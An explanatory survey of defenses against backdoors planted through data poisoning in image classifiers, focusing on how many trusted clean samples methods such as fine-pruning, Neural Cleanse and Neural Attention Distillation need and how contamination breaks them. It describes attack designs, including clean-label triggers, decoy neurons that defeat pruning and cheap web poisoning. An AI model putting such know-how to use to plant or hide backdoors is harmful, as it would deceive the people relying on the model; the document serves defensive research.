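# Backdoor defenses when few trusted clean samples are available

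## What are backdoors, and how does a trusted clean set help remove them?

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. On other inputs the model works as its users expect. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means tampering with some of the model's training examples. Poisoning also includes attacks without a trigger. Flipping labels at random, for instance, only makes the model less accurate, whereas a backdoor lets the attacker steer the model on any input that carries the trigger. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) uses "poisoning" in this broad sense and sorts attacks by whether the attacker alters the labels, the features (for an image, its pixels), or both.

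Many methods for finding or removing backdoors rely on a trusted clean set, which is a set of examples the defender believes are unpoisoned. How well these methods work with only a few dozen examples depends on what they use the examples for.

Suppose an image classifier is trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. An attacker picks 500 of the 50,000 training images, pastes the same small patch onto each, and relabels them all "airplane". Airplane is the target class, the label the attacker wants inputs with the patch to receive. A network trained on this mixture still recognizes frogs and trucks well, but it classifies images with the patch as airplanes. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) ran an attack of this kind with 1% of the images poisoned. Their network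 classified 94.52% of ordinary test images correctly and assigned every patched one to the target class.

The design goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger for a backdoor in a handwritten digit classifier. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label, error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. A user who tests such a model on held-out clean data sees nothing wrong, because none of the test images contains the trigger.

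In the patch example, a careful person could still catch the poison because a frog labeled "airplane" looks odd. In a clean-label attack, the attacker removes that clue by keeping the correct label and changing the image in ways that are hard to see.

### Two defenders

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) distinguish the "model trainer" from the "model recipient" in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. Their paper is about language models, but the distinction also holds for image classifiers.

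A defender who trains the model has a training set that may contain poisoned examples. They can inspect the examples, discard some, change the training procedure, and retrain, but they do not know how many examples the attacker altered, or which ones.

The recipient has a finished model from someone else, perhaps downloaded from a public repository or trained by a hired service, and never sees the training data. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, describe this defender as knowing neither the trigger nor the target class, and as having too little clean data to train a replacement. A recipient with plenty of clean data could discard the suspect model and train a new one. Without it, the remaining option is purification, which means changing the trained model so that its backdoor stops working while it keeps its performance on ordinary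 inputs.

Adapting a model to a new task does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a classifier of American traffic signs, then retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The adapted network's accuracy on Swedish signs fell from 74.9% to 61.6% when the old trigger was present, while the accuracy of a network trained without the backdoor fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

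Most research addresses the recipient of a trained model. In *SoK*, a survey of 183 backdoor defense papers, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) classified nearly 60% of defenses as post-training methods and 33% as methods that act during training.

### What the clean examples do

The simplest way to use the clean set is fine-tuning. The defender continues training the suspect model on these samples, usually at a low learning rate, in the hope that the backdoor fades.

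Clean examples can also guide pruning, which means switching off neurons, channels or weights suspected of carrying the backdoor. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) ran clean inputs through the network, recorded the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removed neurons starting with the least active. They stopped once accuracy on the same clean set had fallen by more than 4%. On three backdoored networks, this cut the attacker's success rate from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

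In trigger reconstruction, the defender searches for an input change that acts like the unknown trigger. Zeng and colleagues explain that this search requires clean images, because the defender looks for a pattern that pushes the model toward one class when pasted onto them. After finding a candidate pattern, the defender can retrain the model on images that carry it but keep their correct labels.

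Distillation trains one network, the student, to match the outputs or internal activity of another, the teacher. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) made the teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the backdoored model on clean images. They then trained the original model, the student, on the same images to classify correctly and to imitate the teacher's internal activity. With 5% of the training data as the clean set, six attacks still succeeded 37.36% of the time on average after fine-tuning alone, and 7.22% of the time when distillation was added.

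A trainer can use clean examples as a reference for filtering the rest of the data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists defenses of this type that assume between 100 and 10,000 trusted images. It also notes that clean examples show only what clean data look like, so a filter built on them has to treat every deviation as suspect. The paper's method adds a few examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned, and judges each remaining image by its similarity to both groups.

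Finally, the defender needs clean examples to check the model's accuracy afterwards. Abad and colleagues describe a clean holdout set, separate from the training data, as a standard assumption in the literature. A model tends to score too well on images it was just tuned on, so a reliable check requires setting aside part of a small supply, which leaves fewer images for the other uses.

### Why fine-tuning on clean data can leave the backdoor in place

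Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign network that became active if and only if the trigger was present. Liu and colleagues used this finding to explain why fine-tuning on clean images can fail to remove a backdoor. Consider a neuron with output a = max(0, w·x + b), where x is its input, w its incoming weights and b its bias. When w·x + b is negative, the output is zero and stays zero under small changes to w, so the gradient for w is zero. The gradient for each outgoing weight is proportional to a, so it is also zero. Training uses these gradients to update the weights, so if no clean image activates the neuron, fine-tuning on clean images leaves it unchanged and it still responds to the trigger.

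The results in *Fine-Pruning* partly fit this account. Fine-tuning completely removed the backdoor from the face recognizer, but the attack still succeeded 43.5% of the time on spoken digits. On the traffic-sign network, where any wrong label counted as a success, the attack's success rate fell only from 99.1% to 92.1%.

But dormant neurons cannot be the whole explanation, because a backdoor does not need them. Liu and colleagues designed an attack that first prunes the dormant neurons, trains the backdoor into those that remain, and then restores the pruned ones as decoys. When they tested it on a spoken-digit network, pruning enough neurons to reduce the attack's success rate to 13% also lowered clean accuracy by 55%. A backdoor can also share neurons with normal behavior without being designed to. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies clean-label backdoors in spiking networks, whose units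 communicate in discrete pulses, and reports that the trigger ends up in neurons that also do normal work. Pruning could not remove the backdoor within the permitted accuracy loss.

A second explanation is that the training signal is small. A backdoored model already classifies clean images well, so fine-tuning on them has little error to correct. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested this on the Blended attack, whose trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole image. They fine-tuned for 100 epochs on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, and the attack's success rate fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. Gradients were tiny throughout, and neurons tied to the backdoor changed no more than the others did.

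Heavier poisoning can be easier to undo. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared a clean-label attack at two poisoning rates. With 5% of the data poisoned, the model classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before tuning, and tuning changed its internal activity little. With 10% poisoned, it started at 92%, and tuning changed its activity much more. Min and colleagues saw the same pattern with the patch trigger, where fine-tuning worked at rates of 10% and above and failed at 5% and below. They attribute this to the network's internal features, which separate triggered images from clean ones at high rates and mix them at low rates. At a 1% rate, fine-tuning left the attack at 99.83% success and lowered accuracy from 94.52% to 92.12%.

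More clean data may not remove a backdoor on its own. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tests whether scarcity is the problem by fine-tuning on every clean sample available. Error on clean images kept falling, but the weights stayed in a region where the backdoor still worked. Min and colleagues, by contrast, replaced the final layer of the 1% model with random weights, froze it, and tuned the rest of the network on clean images. Attack success dropped to 3.18%, at 91.56% accuracy. Clean images can therefore be enough to remove a backdoor, provided that the procedure forces the network away from its starting point.

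All of these accounts share the fact that clean data does not activate the backdoor, which *BAN* (2024) states most simply. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes error on clean images, and a model with a backdoor can score as well on them as a model without one. The more elaborate defenses all add something to training to help remove the backdoor, such as a reconstructed trigger, a teacher model to imitate, or a penalty for staying close to the old weights.

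### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, so lower is better for the defender. Zeng and colleagues count only images from other classes. Otherwise, in the running example, where a tenth of the test images are airplanes, even a flawless model with no backdoor would have an ASR of about 10%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger.

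A defense can easily do well on clean accuracy or ASR alone. Doing nothing keeps clean accuracy intact, and a model that labels every picture "frog" has an ASR of zero. Real defenses tend toward one extreme or the other. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, ABL, a training-time method, reduced the ASR of one clean-label attack to 0.00%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.49% to 48.06%. Neural Cleanse, a trigger-reconstruction method, kept 91.91% clean accuracy against the Blended attack but left the ASR at 84.31%.

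Some papers merge the two into a defense effectiveness rate, which Wu and colleagues define as

DER = ½ × (1 + max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy)).

Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defense scores close to 1. The ABL result above scores 0.81 even though the classifier gets more than half of its ordinary images wrong, so the merged score is a poor substitute for the two separate measurements.

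A model with a low attack success rate (ASR) and high clean accuracy may still misclassify triggered images. For example, it may label a frog image containing the trigger as a deer, even though deer is not the attacker's target class. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model labels correctly.

Abad and colleagues found that researchers report attack success rate (ASR) for about 65% of defenses at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only 48% and 39%. They also tested 16 defenses on ImageNet-1K, a benchmark with more than a million images, and all but META-SIFT either failed to stop the attack or badly damaged the classifier. Researchers can measure ASR because they planted the trigger, but a defender in the field has no trigger to test with and can directly check only clean accuracy.

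### Percentages and counts

Papers usually give the size of the clean set as a percentage of the training data, but the number of images is more useful to a defender who must verify each one. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of its ten classes.

| Share of CIFAR-10 training data | Images | Images per class |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 250 |
| 1% | 500 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 5 |
| 0.02% | 10 | 1 |

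Converting images per class to a percentage depends on the dataset. CIFAR-100 also has 50,000 training images, but it has 100 classes, so one image per class is 100 images, or 0.2% of the training set. Later sections give both counts and percentages.

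## How many trusted clean examples can a defender obtain?

Published defenses require from about 20 to more than 10,000 trusted images. In most experiments, researchers can get these images without effort because they poisoned the data themselves and know which images are clean. A defender outside the laboratory has to collect or check each image, and people are bad at spotting the least visible poisons.

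### The set sizes that defenses assume

Han and colleagues surveyed how many verified clean examples earlier defenses need. The table gives their figures, with a short description of each defense.

| Defense | What it does | Trusted examples assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Flags poisoned images by their frequency content | 100 |
| MW-Net | Learns how much weight to give each training example when some labels are wrong | 100 |
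| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs the trigger, then retrains the model to ignore it | 1,000 |
| I-BAU | Removes a backdoor by a related form of trigger reconstruction | 1,000 |
| MNTD | Judges whether a whole model contains a backdoor | 1,000 |
| De-Pois | Filters poisoned examples out of a training set | 20% of the training data (10,000 images for CIFAR-10) |

According to Han and colleagues, De-Pois's accuracy and F1 score both fall from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as the share of training data verified as clean shrinks to 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, that share would be 250 images. The F1 score combines the share of poisons caught with the share of flagged examples that are poisons.

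Purification studies tend to set the number of clean examples as a percentage of the training data. Wei and colleagues gave every method they compared 5%, in line with earlier work. Studies of newer defenses often use a fixed number per class instead. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) assumes a clean validation set of, for example, ten images per class. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 per class by default, which comes to 300 images for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100, and 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

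SCR illustrates why a defense may need that many. It rebuilds the network's internal features for each training image as a weighted average of the features of trusted images from the same class. If the rebuilt features differ from the originals in the same way for many images in a class, the method treats the class as suspect. On each of three datasets, SCR with 30 trusted references per class caught more than 99.5% of poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones. Yang and colleagues tried between 3 and 50 references and found that detection suffered with very few and leveled off at around 30.

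They give two reasons for the loss. A handful of frog photographs cannot represent all the ways a frog can look, so harmless differences stay in the remainder. The references also determine the cutoff above which an image counts as poisoned:

cutoff = mean + t × s × √(1 + 1/m)

Here m is the number of references in the class, the mean and standard deviation s are calculated from those references' scores, and t is a value from Student's t-distribution that grows as m shrinks. At the 1% significance level that Yang and colleagues use, the cutoff is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean with 30 references and about 8 with three. With only three references, the method therefore flags a poisoned image only if its score is much further above the mean.

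### Where trusted examples come from

A defender can collect new examples, reuse data that someone set aside before training, or inspect untrusted data and keep whatever looks clean.

New examples are the safest choice because the defender knows their origin and does not have to recognize a trigger. Zeng and colleagues accept that a defender with a trusted source of data can easily obtain a clean set. The recipient of a traffic-sign classifier could photograph ten examples of each sign, which would take 430 photographs for GTSRB, a German traffic-sign benchmark with 43 classes. The work grows with the number of classes. ImageNet-1K would take 1,000 photographs at one per class and 30,000 at 30 per class. New photographs may also differ from the training data in lighting or style, and Wei and colleagues found that purifying a model with such data lowers its accuracy on clean inputs.

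Most experiments rely on data set aside in advance. Wei and colleagues reserved 5% of each benchmark and poisoned only the rest, which guarantees that the reserved images are clean. They built a second clean set from the poisoned training data, using their record of which images they had altered. They treated the results from this second set as an upper bound on what a defender could achieve with filtered training data.

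A real defender lacks that record and may lack the guarantee too. If an attacker poisons a web source before anyone splits the data, the training and test sets will contain poison at about the same rate. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* describes a defender who trains on data that may come from the internet and cannot be sure it is clean. Following earlier work, the paper assumes that this defender still has a clean validation set.

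Abad and colleagues say it is unrealistic to assume that people who download models from public repositories such as Hugging Face have access to clean training data. They recommend designing defenses around data that the model did not train on but that comes from the same distribution, though the defender still has to find such data.

Defenders fall back on inspecting the data when every available source is untrusted. Zeng and colleagues argue that this lack of trusted sources has become common because developers increasingly train on data scraped from the internet or bought from vendors.

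### What checking costs

The effort of verification grows in proportion to the number of examples, as Han and colleagues point out. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) uses a subset of ImageNet with 6,000 classes and 7.8 million images. Checking 1% of it would mean inspecting over 78,000 images, more than GTSRB or CIFAR-100 contains. At an illustrative ten seconds per image, that would take about 217 hours, compared with seven hours for 5% of CIFAR-10 and less than two minutes for ten images.

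For large models, even clean data equal to 1% of the training set may be too little. Schneider and colleagues poisoned 2,000 images, about 0.16% of ImageNet-1K, to plant a backdoor with a separate trigger for each of the 1,000 classes. The attack succeeded 80.1% of the time. They tested four defenses with about 12,800 clean images each and stopped any defense that reduced clean accuracy by more than 2%. Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse and Neural Attention Distillation each lowered the success rate by ten percentage points or less. They needed about 40% of the clean dataset, or 512,466 images, to remove the backdoor completely by fine-tuning.

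This case is unusually hard because every class is a target, whereas Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for one class that stands out from the others. The previous section also showed that fine-tuning alone is a weak way to use clean data. Still, the experiment shows that a defender cannot assume the percentage of clean data that works on CIFAR-10 will also work on a larger dataset.

At the other extreme, Han and colleagues' own defense compares training images with just 22 verified images on CIFAR-10. Twenty are clean, two from each class, and an expert has confirmed that the other two are poisoned. This count excludes any other images checked to find those two. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, 1% of the training images are poisoned, so an expert who checks images at random and makes no mistakes would need to check about 200 to find two. An expert who misses 86% of poisoned images would need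 to check about 1,400. A defender who has already investigated an attack may not need to search, and Han and colleagues name incident response as one source of confirmed poisons.

### What inspectors miss

Seven hours of checking would be a modest effort for a clean set if people could reliably recognize poisoned images. To test whether they can, Zeng and colleagues made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 100 images in each, using a different attack for each dataset. They poisoned the same 100 positions every time, so the choice of images could not make one attack seem harder to spot than another.

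Forty-eight annotators from three data-labeling companies reviewed the images, with three annotators assigned to each dataset. Each annotator saw only one dataset, so they could not learn from earlier attacks. A web page showed each image with its label, and the annotator decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

People caught most poisoned samples when the attack changed the label. They missed 8.33% when random relabeling was the only change, and an average of 10.8% across ten attacks that altered both the label and the image. Against five attacks that changed only the image, they missed over 86%, compared with about 90% for someone flagging a tenth of the images at random.

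The annotators also rejected 9.13% of the clean images. If they had flagged image-only poisons at the same rate, they would have missed about 91% of them, so they did only slightly better than if they couldn't tell these poisons from clean images.

The study's design limits how far these numbers generalize. Only three people examined each attack, and the figure for relabeling comes from a single dataset. The participants were professional labelers, not necessarily experts in data forensics, and they were asked whether image and label matched, which directed their attention to labels. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of resolution to future work. The reported rates are averages over individuals, so they do not measure how well a group would do by comparing answers.

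*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) includes a later test in which 20 participants first learned what backdoor triggers typically look like, then tried to pick the one poisoned image from each group of five. There were 200 groups for each of three datasets, two of which had high-resolution images. The participants' error rate was statistically indistinguishable from the 80% expected from guessing, even though the task was easier than real inspection because they knew that every group contained exactly one poisoned image. The test covers only the attack that the paper introduces, but it suggests that low resolution was not the main reason for the earlier failures.

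Existing software did not reliably identify clean images in Zeng and colleagues' tests. They used five automated methods to pick the 100 images per class most likely to be clean. In one test, a third of the target class carried a patch trigger and a false label, so a random pick from that class would be 66.7% clean. The five methods' selections were between 62% and 76% clean. Against a clean-label attack called Narcissus, one method selected only poisoned images for the target class. META-SIFT, the selection algorithm the paper proposes, did much better, and a later section on substitutes for clean data describes it.

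### What a few poisons do to a defense

To test whether defenses tolerate a contaminated set, Zeng and colleagues ran five defenses, each first with a purely clean set and then with one that contained some poison.

| Defense | Poison in the clean set | Measure | Pure set | Contaminated set | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 in 100 | Share of poisons detected (higher is better) | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% by guessing |
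| I-BAU | 8 in 1,000 | Attack success rate (lower is better) | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% with no defense |
| MNTD | 10 in 1,000 | Area under the ROC curve (higher is better) | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% by guessing |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 in 1,000 | Attack success rate (lower is better) | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% with no defense |
| MW-Net | 20 in 100 | Accuracy (higher is better) | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% with no defense |

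The area under the ROC curve, used for MNTD, measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

Zeng and colleagues write that in their experiment, performance degrades significantly with less than 1% of poison in the clean set, and Han and colleagues repeat that threshold for all five defenses. Only the I-BAU test used less than 1%, while the other four used between 1% and 20%. The table cannot show where the decline begins because it has only one contaminated set per defense.

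The defenses also differ widely in how much contamination of the trusted set they tolerate. The fairest comparison is between I-BAU and Neural Cleanse, which were both tested against the same kind of attack on the same traffic-sign dataset with 1,000 trusted images. With 0.8% contamination, I-BAU kept about 18% of the reduction in attack success that it achieves with a clean set. Neural Cleanse kept about 44% of its own reduction with nearly four times as much contamination.

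Zeng and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods retrain the model. Both paste a reconstructed trigger onto some of the correctly labeled trusted images. A poisoned image in the trusted set counteracts these examples because it carries the real trigger and the attacker's label. I-BAU pastes the trigger onto fewer images, so a few poisoned images can outweigh them.

MW-Net was far more tolerant of contamination in its "clean" set. The researchers had randomly changed 20% of the labels in its training data, and the "clean" set had wrong labels at the same rate, yet accuracy was still about 12 percentage points higher than with no defense. However, random label errors do not push the model toward one particular class, so this result is only weak evidence of how MW-Net would perform against a backdoor.

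The figure for the frequency detector needs caution because a separate experiment in the same paper gave varied results. Zeng and colleagues drew the detector's 100 trusted images at random from data with 5% poison, so about five would be poisoned. The detector still found 44.88% of the poisons from a patch attack, compared with 3.11% in the test with a single poison. Across five attacks, its detection rate with randomly drawn sets ranged from 0.23% to 53.42%. Contamination clearly disables this detector, but how much its detection rate drops depends on details that are not in the table.

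The same experiment also tested the defenses with 1,000 unverified images drawn at random from the poisoned traffic-sign data. Across five attacks, Neural Cleanse left the attack success rate between 59% and 71%. I-BAU left it between 93% and 99%, nearly the same as with no defense.

### The chance that the whole set is clean

The inspection study makes it possible to estimate how often a defender ends up with a pure set. Suppose that a share p of the untrusted images contains poison, that inspectors miss a share m of those, and that they never reject a clean image. Among the images they accept, the share that is still poisoned is

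r = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If the defender then draws n accepted images at random from a large pool, all of them are clean with probability (1 − r)ⁿ.

If an attack that changes only the image poisons 5% of the images, and inspection misses 86% of those, then the poisoned share of the accepted images is r = 0.043 / 0.993, or about 4.3%. The chance that all accepted images are clean is about 64% for ten images and about 1% for 100. Without inspection, the chance for ten images would be 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so inspection hardly helps.

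A poisoning rate of 5% is high for web data. Schneider and colleagues needed a rate of only 0.16%, and Han and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a large web dataset by buying expired domains. The table below therefore repeats the calculation for a poisoning rate of 0.1%. It also includes attacks that change both the image and the label, using the 10.8% miss rate from the inspection study.

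| Poison in the source data | What the attack changes | Poison among accepted images | 10 images all clean | 100 images all clean | 1,000 images all clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Image only | 4.3% | 64% | 1% | Practically never |
| 5% | Image and label | 0.57% | 94% | 57% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | Image only | 0.086% | 99% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.1% | Image and label | 0.011% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In every row, a smaller set is more likely to be completely clean. At 5% poison, a defender relying on inspection alone has a reasonable chance of obtaining a completely clean set of ten images, but almost no chance of obtaining one of 1,000.

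Some of the assumptions behind these numbers are optimistic. In practice, inspectors also reject some clean images, which raises the share of poisoned images among those they accept. With the study's 9.13% rejection rate for clean images, the chance that ten images are all clean falls from 64% to 61% in the first row.

A clean-label attack puts all of its poison in one class, so a defender is more likely to get a clean set by sampling at random than by taking the same number of images from every class, as many defenses call for. Poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10's training data, a rate that Yang and colleagues test, poisons half of the target class. After inspection, about 46% of the accepted images in that class would still be poisoned. A defender who then takes one image per class has a 54% chance of a clean set, compared with 64% for ten images sampled at random from all classes.

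Asking several people to check each image helps only if the poison is visible. Suppose that 5% of the images are poisoned, that three inspectors make independent errors at the rates in the study, and that the defender keeps an image only if all three accept it. For attacks that change both the label and the image, the share of poison among accepted images falls to about 0.009%, and a set of 1,000 accepted images has a 92% chance of being entirely clean. For attacks that change only the image, the share falls only to about 4.3%, because the inspectors reject clean images almost as often as poisoned ones. Real inspectors probably overlook the same difficult images, so even the result for attacks that change the label is optimistic.

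Against invisible changes, the defender is better off knowing where the images came from, which is more practical with a small set. Someone who needs ten images can take new photographs or trace each existing image to a source the attacker could not have reached. Han and colleagues similarly argue that certifying a few dozen examples is easier than certifying hundreds or thousands.

However, a single poisoned example makes up a larger share of a small set, even though the expected share of poison is r at any size. One poisoned image among ten is 10% contamination, more than twelve times the level at which I-BAU failed. With 5% poison from an image-only attack, 36% of ten-image sets are at least this contaminated. A set of 1,000 from the source with 0.1% poison is less likely to be perfectly clean, but it would contain about one poisoned image on average, well below the eight that Zeng and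 colleagues tested. It is still unclear whether defenses built for a few dozen examples can survive a single poisoned one. Han and colleagues did not test their method with a poisoned image among its 20 supposedly clean references, and they list the experiment as future work.

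## How does distillation use the clean set, and how does it degrade as the set shrinks?

Many later papers extend Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), the defense by Li and colleagues described earlier, or use it as a baseline. With 2,500 trusted CIFAR-10 images, NAD removes most of the backdoors in the original tests. With 500 images, the attacks still succeed about a third of the time.

### How Neural Attention Distillation works

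In NAD, the teacher is a copy of the backdoored model fine-tuned on the clean set, and the student is the original model. The defender trains the student on the same images while keeping the teacher's weights fixed. The training loss penalizes wrong predictions and differences between the student's internal activations and the teacher's.

NAD compares internal activity through attention maps. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels. Each channel responds to a different feature, and each position in the grid corresponds to a region of the image. To get the attention map, NAD squares every activation and adds up the channels at each position:

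A(F) = Σᵢ |Fᵢ|²

Here Fᵢ is the grid for channel i. The result is a single grid that shows where in the image the layer is most active, but not which channels are responsible.

NAD then divides each map by its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and measures the distance between the teacher's map (T) and the student's (S):

d = ‖ A(F_T) / ‖A(F_T)‖ − A(F_S) / ‖A(F_S)‖ ‖

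Because of the division, d depends only on the pattern of activity. If every activation in the student doubled, the values in its map would quadruple, but d would stay the same.

The table works through a made-up layer with two channels and four positions.

| Position | Teacher's two channels | Student's two channels | Teacher's map | Student's map | Teacher's map, normalized | Student's map, normalized |
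|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Top right | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Bottom left | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bottom right | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both maps have length 5. The normalized maps differ by 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.6, so the distance is √0.56, or about 0.75. Most of it comes from the bottom right, where the student is far more active than the teacher. Training reduces the distance by shifting the student's activity toward the top left.

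The full training loss, averaged over the clean images, is

loss = cross-entropy + β × (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. The three distances come from the three groups of layers in the network Li and colleagues used, and β is the weight on those distances.

A larger β removes more of the backdoor but eventually makes the classifier much less accurate. At β = 50,000, the network lost more than half its accuracy. Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, but a defender who does not know the attack cannot do this. For practical use, they suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level.

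Li and colleagues also tried matching the raw channels instead of the summed maps. Against a corner-patch attack, this left the ASR at 98.44%, compared with 3.81% for the maps. They suggest that the sum gathers a trigger's effect, which may be scattered across many channels, in one place, and that it may also pass a gradient to neurons that clean images do not activate, so that training can change them.

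The formula only partly supports the second explanation. The derivative of |Fᵢ|² is 2Fᵢ, so the map gives a gradient to channels that respond even weakly to clean images, but none to a channel whose activation is exactly zero. Another possible reason is that the map constrains the student less than matching every channel does. The last group of layers has 64 channels, and the student can redistribute activity among them without changing the sum. Matching every channel ties the student to a teacher that still closely resembles the backdoored model on clean images.

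### Results with 5%, 20% and 1% clean data

Li and colleagues tested six attacks on WRN-16-1, a small image classifier. Five used CIFAR-10, and the sixth, Refool, used the GTSRB traffic sign dataset. The table shows the ASR when the clean set is 5% of the training data.

| Attack | Trigger | Share of data poisoned | No defense | Fine-tuning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Checkerboard patch in a corner | 10% | 100% | 17.18% | 4.77% |
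| Trojan | Small square computed from the network's last layer | 5% | 100% | 71.76% | 19.63% |
| Blend | Faint random noise over the whole image | 10% | 99.97% | 36.60% | 4.04% |
| Clean Label | Corner patch plus noise, with correct labels | 8% | 99.21% | 75.08% | 9.18% |
| SIG | Faint stripes, with correct labels | 8% | 99.91% | 9.18% | 2.52% |
| Refool | Artificial reflection | 8% | 95.16% | 14.38% | 3.18% |
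| Average | | | 99.04% | 37.36% | 7.22% |

Average clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%, almost the same loss as with fine-tuning alone. The Trojan attack, which had the lowest poisoning rate, was the hardest for NAD to remove. This fits the earlier finding that light poisoning is harder to undo, but the effect of the rate cannot be separated from that of the trigger with only one attack.

Distilling attention maps with NAD can weaken a backdoor even when the trigger overlaps the object. Li and colleagues tested this by moving the patch to the center of the image, where most CIFAR-10 objects are. NAD lowered the ASR to 5.83%, while fine-tuning left it at 90.77%.

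NAD is much less effective with a smaller clean set. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images (20% of the training data), it brought the average ASR close to zero and lowered clean accuracy by 2.66 percentage points. With 500 images (1%), it reduced the average ASR only to 35.93% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.69 points. NAD with 500 images is about as effective against backdoors as plain fine-tuning with 2,500.

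Yue, Xia and colleagues (2022) later got less favorable results in *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense*, where they ran NAD against the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 with the same small network. The ASR was 5.76% with 5% clean data, but they describe the improvement with 1% as negligible.

Their results on other datasets show that the number of images per class does not predict the outcome by itself. With 5% clean data, NAD lowered the ASR of BadNets to 4.85% on GTSRB and 4.84% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. These clean sets contained about 1,330 and 1,300 images. GTSRB has 43 classes, so its clean set had about 31 images per class, fewer than the 50 per class that failed on CIFAR-10. The total number of images fits the results better, since about 1,300 were enough on GTSRB and the ImageNet subset, while 500 were not enough on CIFAR-10. But this compares only one attack across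 three datasets, which also differ in difficulty.

### Why a small clean set hurts twice

NAD uses the same images to make the teacher and to train the student, so a shortage harms both steps.

The teacher is useful only if it differs from the backdoored model. If fine-tuning on a few images hardly changes the teacher, its attention maps start out nearly identical to the student's, and the distance between them is too small to change the student much. The cross-entropy term then provides only the same weak signal as plain fine-tuning.

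Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, identify this problem in graph neural networks, which classify structures such as molecules. They measured how much clean data fine-tuning and distillation need to remove a backdoor from three types of network trained on a dataset of protein graphs. Their distillation baseline matched the networks' internal activity directly, without attention maps. Before any defense, the attack success rate (ASR) was 93.88%. The table shows the ASR averaged over the three networks.

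| Clean data | Fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70.9% | 64.3% |
| 10% | 59.6% | 50.8% |
| 15% | 52.6% | 34.2% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 34.6% |

With 5% clean data, distillation improves on fine-tuning by less than seven percentage points. Zhang and colleagues write that distillation needs at least 15% clean data to bring the ASR down to 25%, but only one of the three networks got that low at 15%, and another was still at 59.21% with 20%. Their own method, GraphNAD, uses attention maps designed for graphs and compares how activity changes from layer to layer. It lowers the ASR below 5% with 3% clean data. The amount of clean data that distillation needs therefore depends heavily on what the student has to match.

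Li and colleagues tested the teacher's role by changing which networks served as teacher and student. The ASR fell only slightly when the untreated backdoored model taught a fine-tuned student, but it fell sharply when both were fine-tuned copies. Much of NAD's effect therefore comes from the teacher. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) similarly write in *MEDIC* that NAD depends on the quality of the first fine-tuning step.

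A defender could avoid a backdoored teacher by training one from scratch on the clean set, but that teacher is a poor classifier. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, it reached only 61.21% accuracy. Against BadNets, its student had an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.55% and an accuracy of 74.53%, compared with 4.77% and 81.17% when the teacher was a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model. Even with 10,000 images, the student of the teacher trained from scratch had an ASR only 0.15 points lower than the student of the fine-tuned teacher, and its accuracy was 2.5 points lower.

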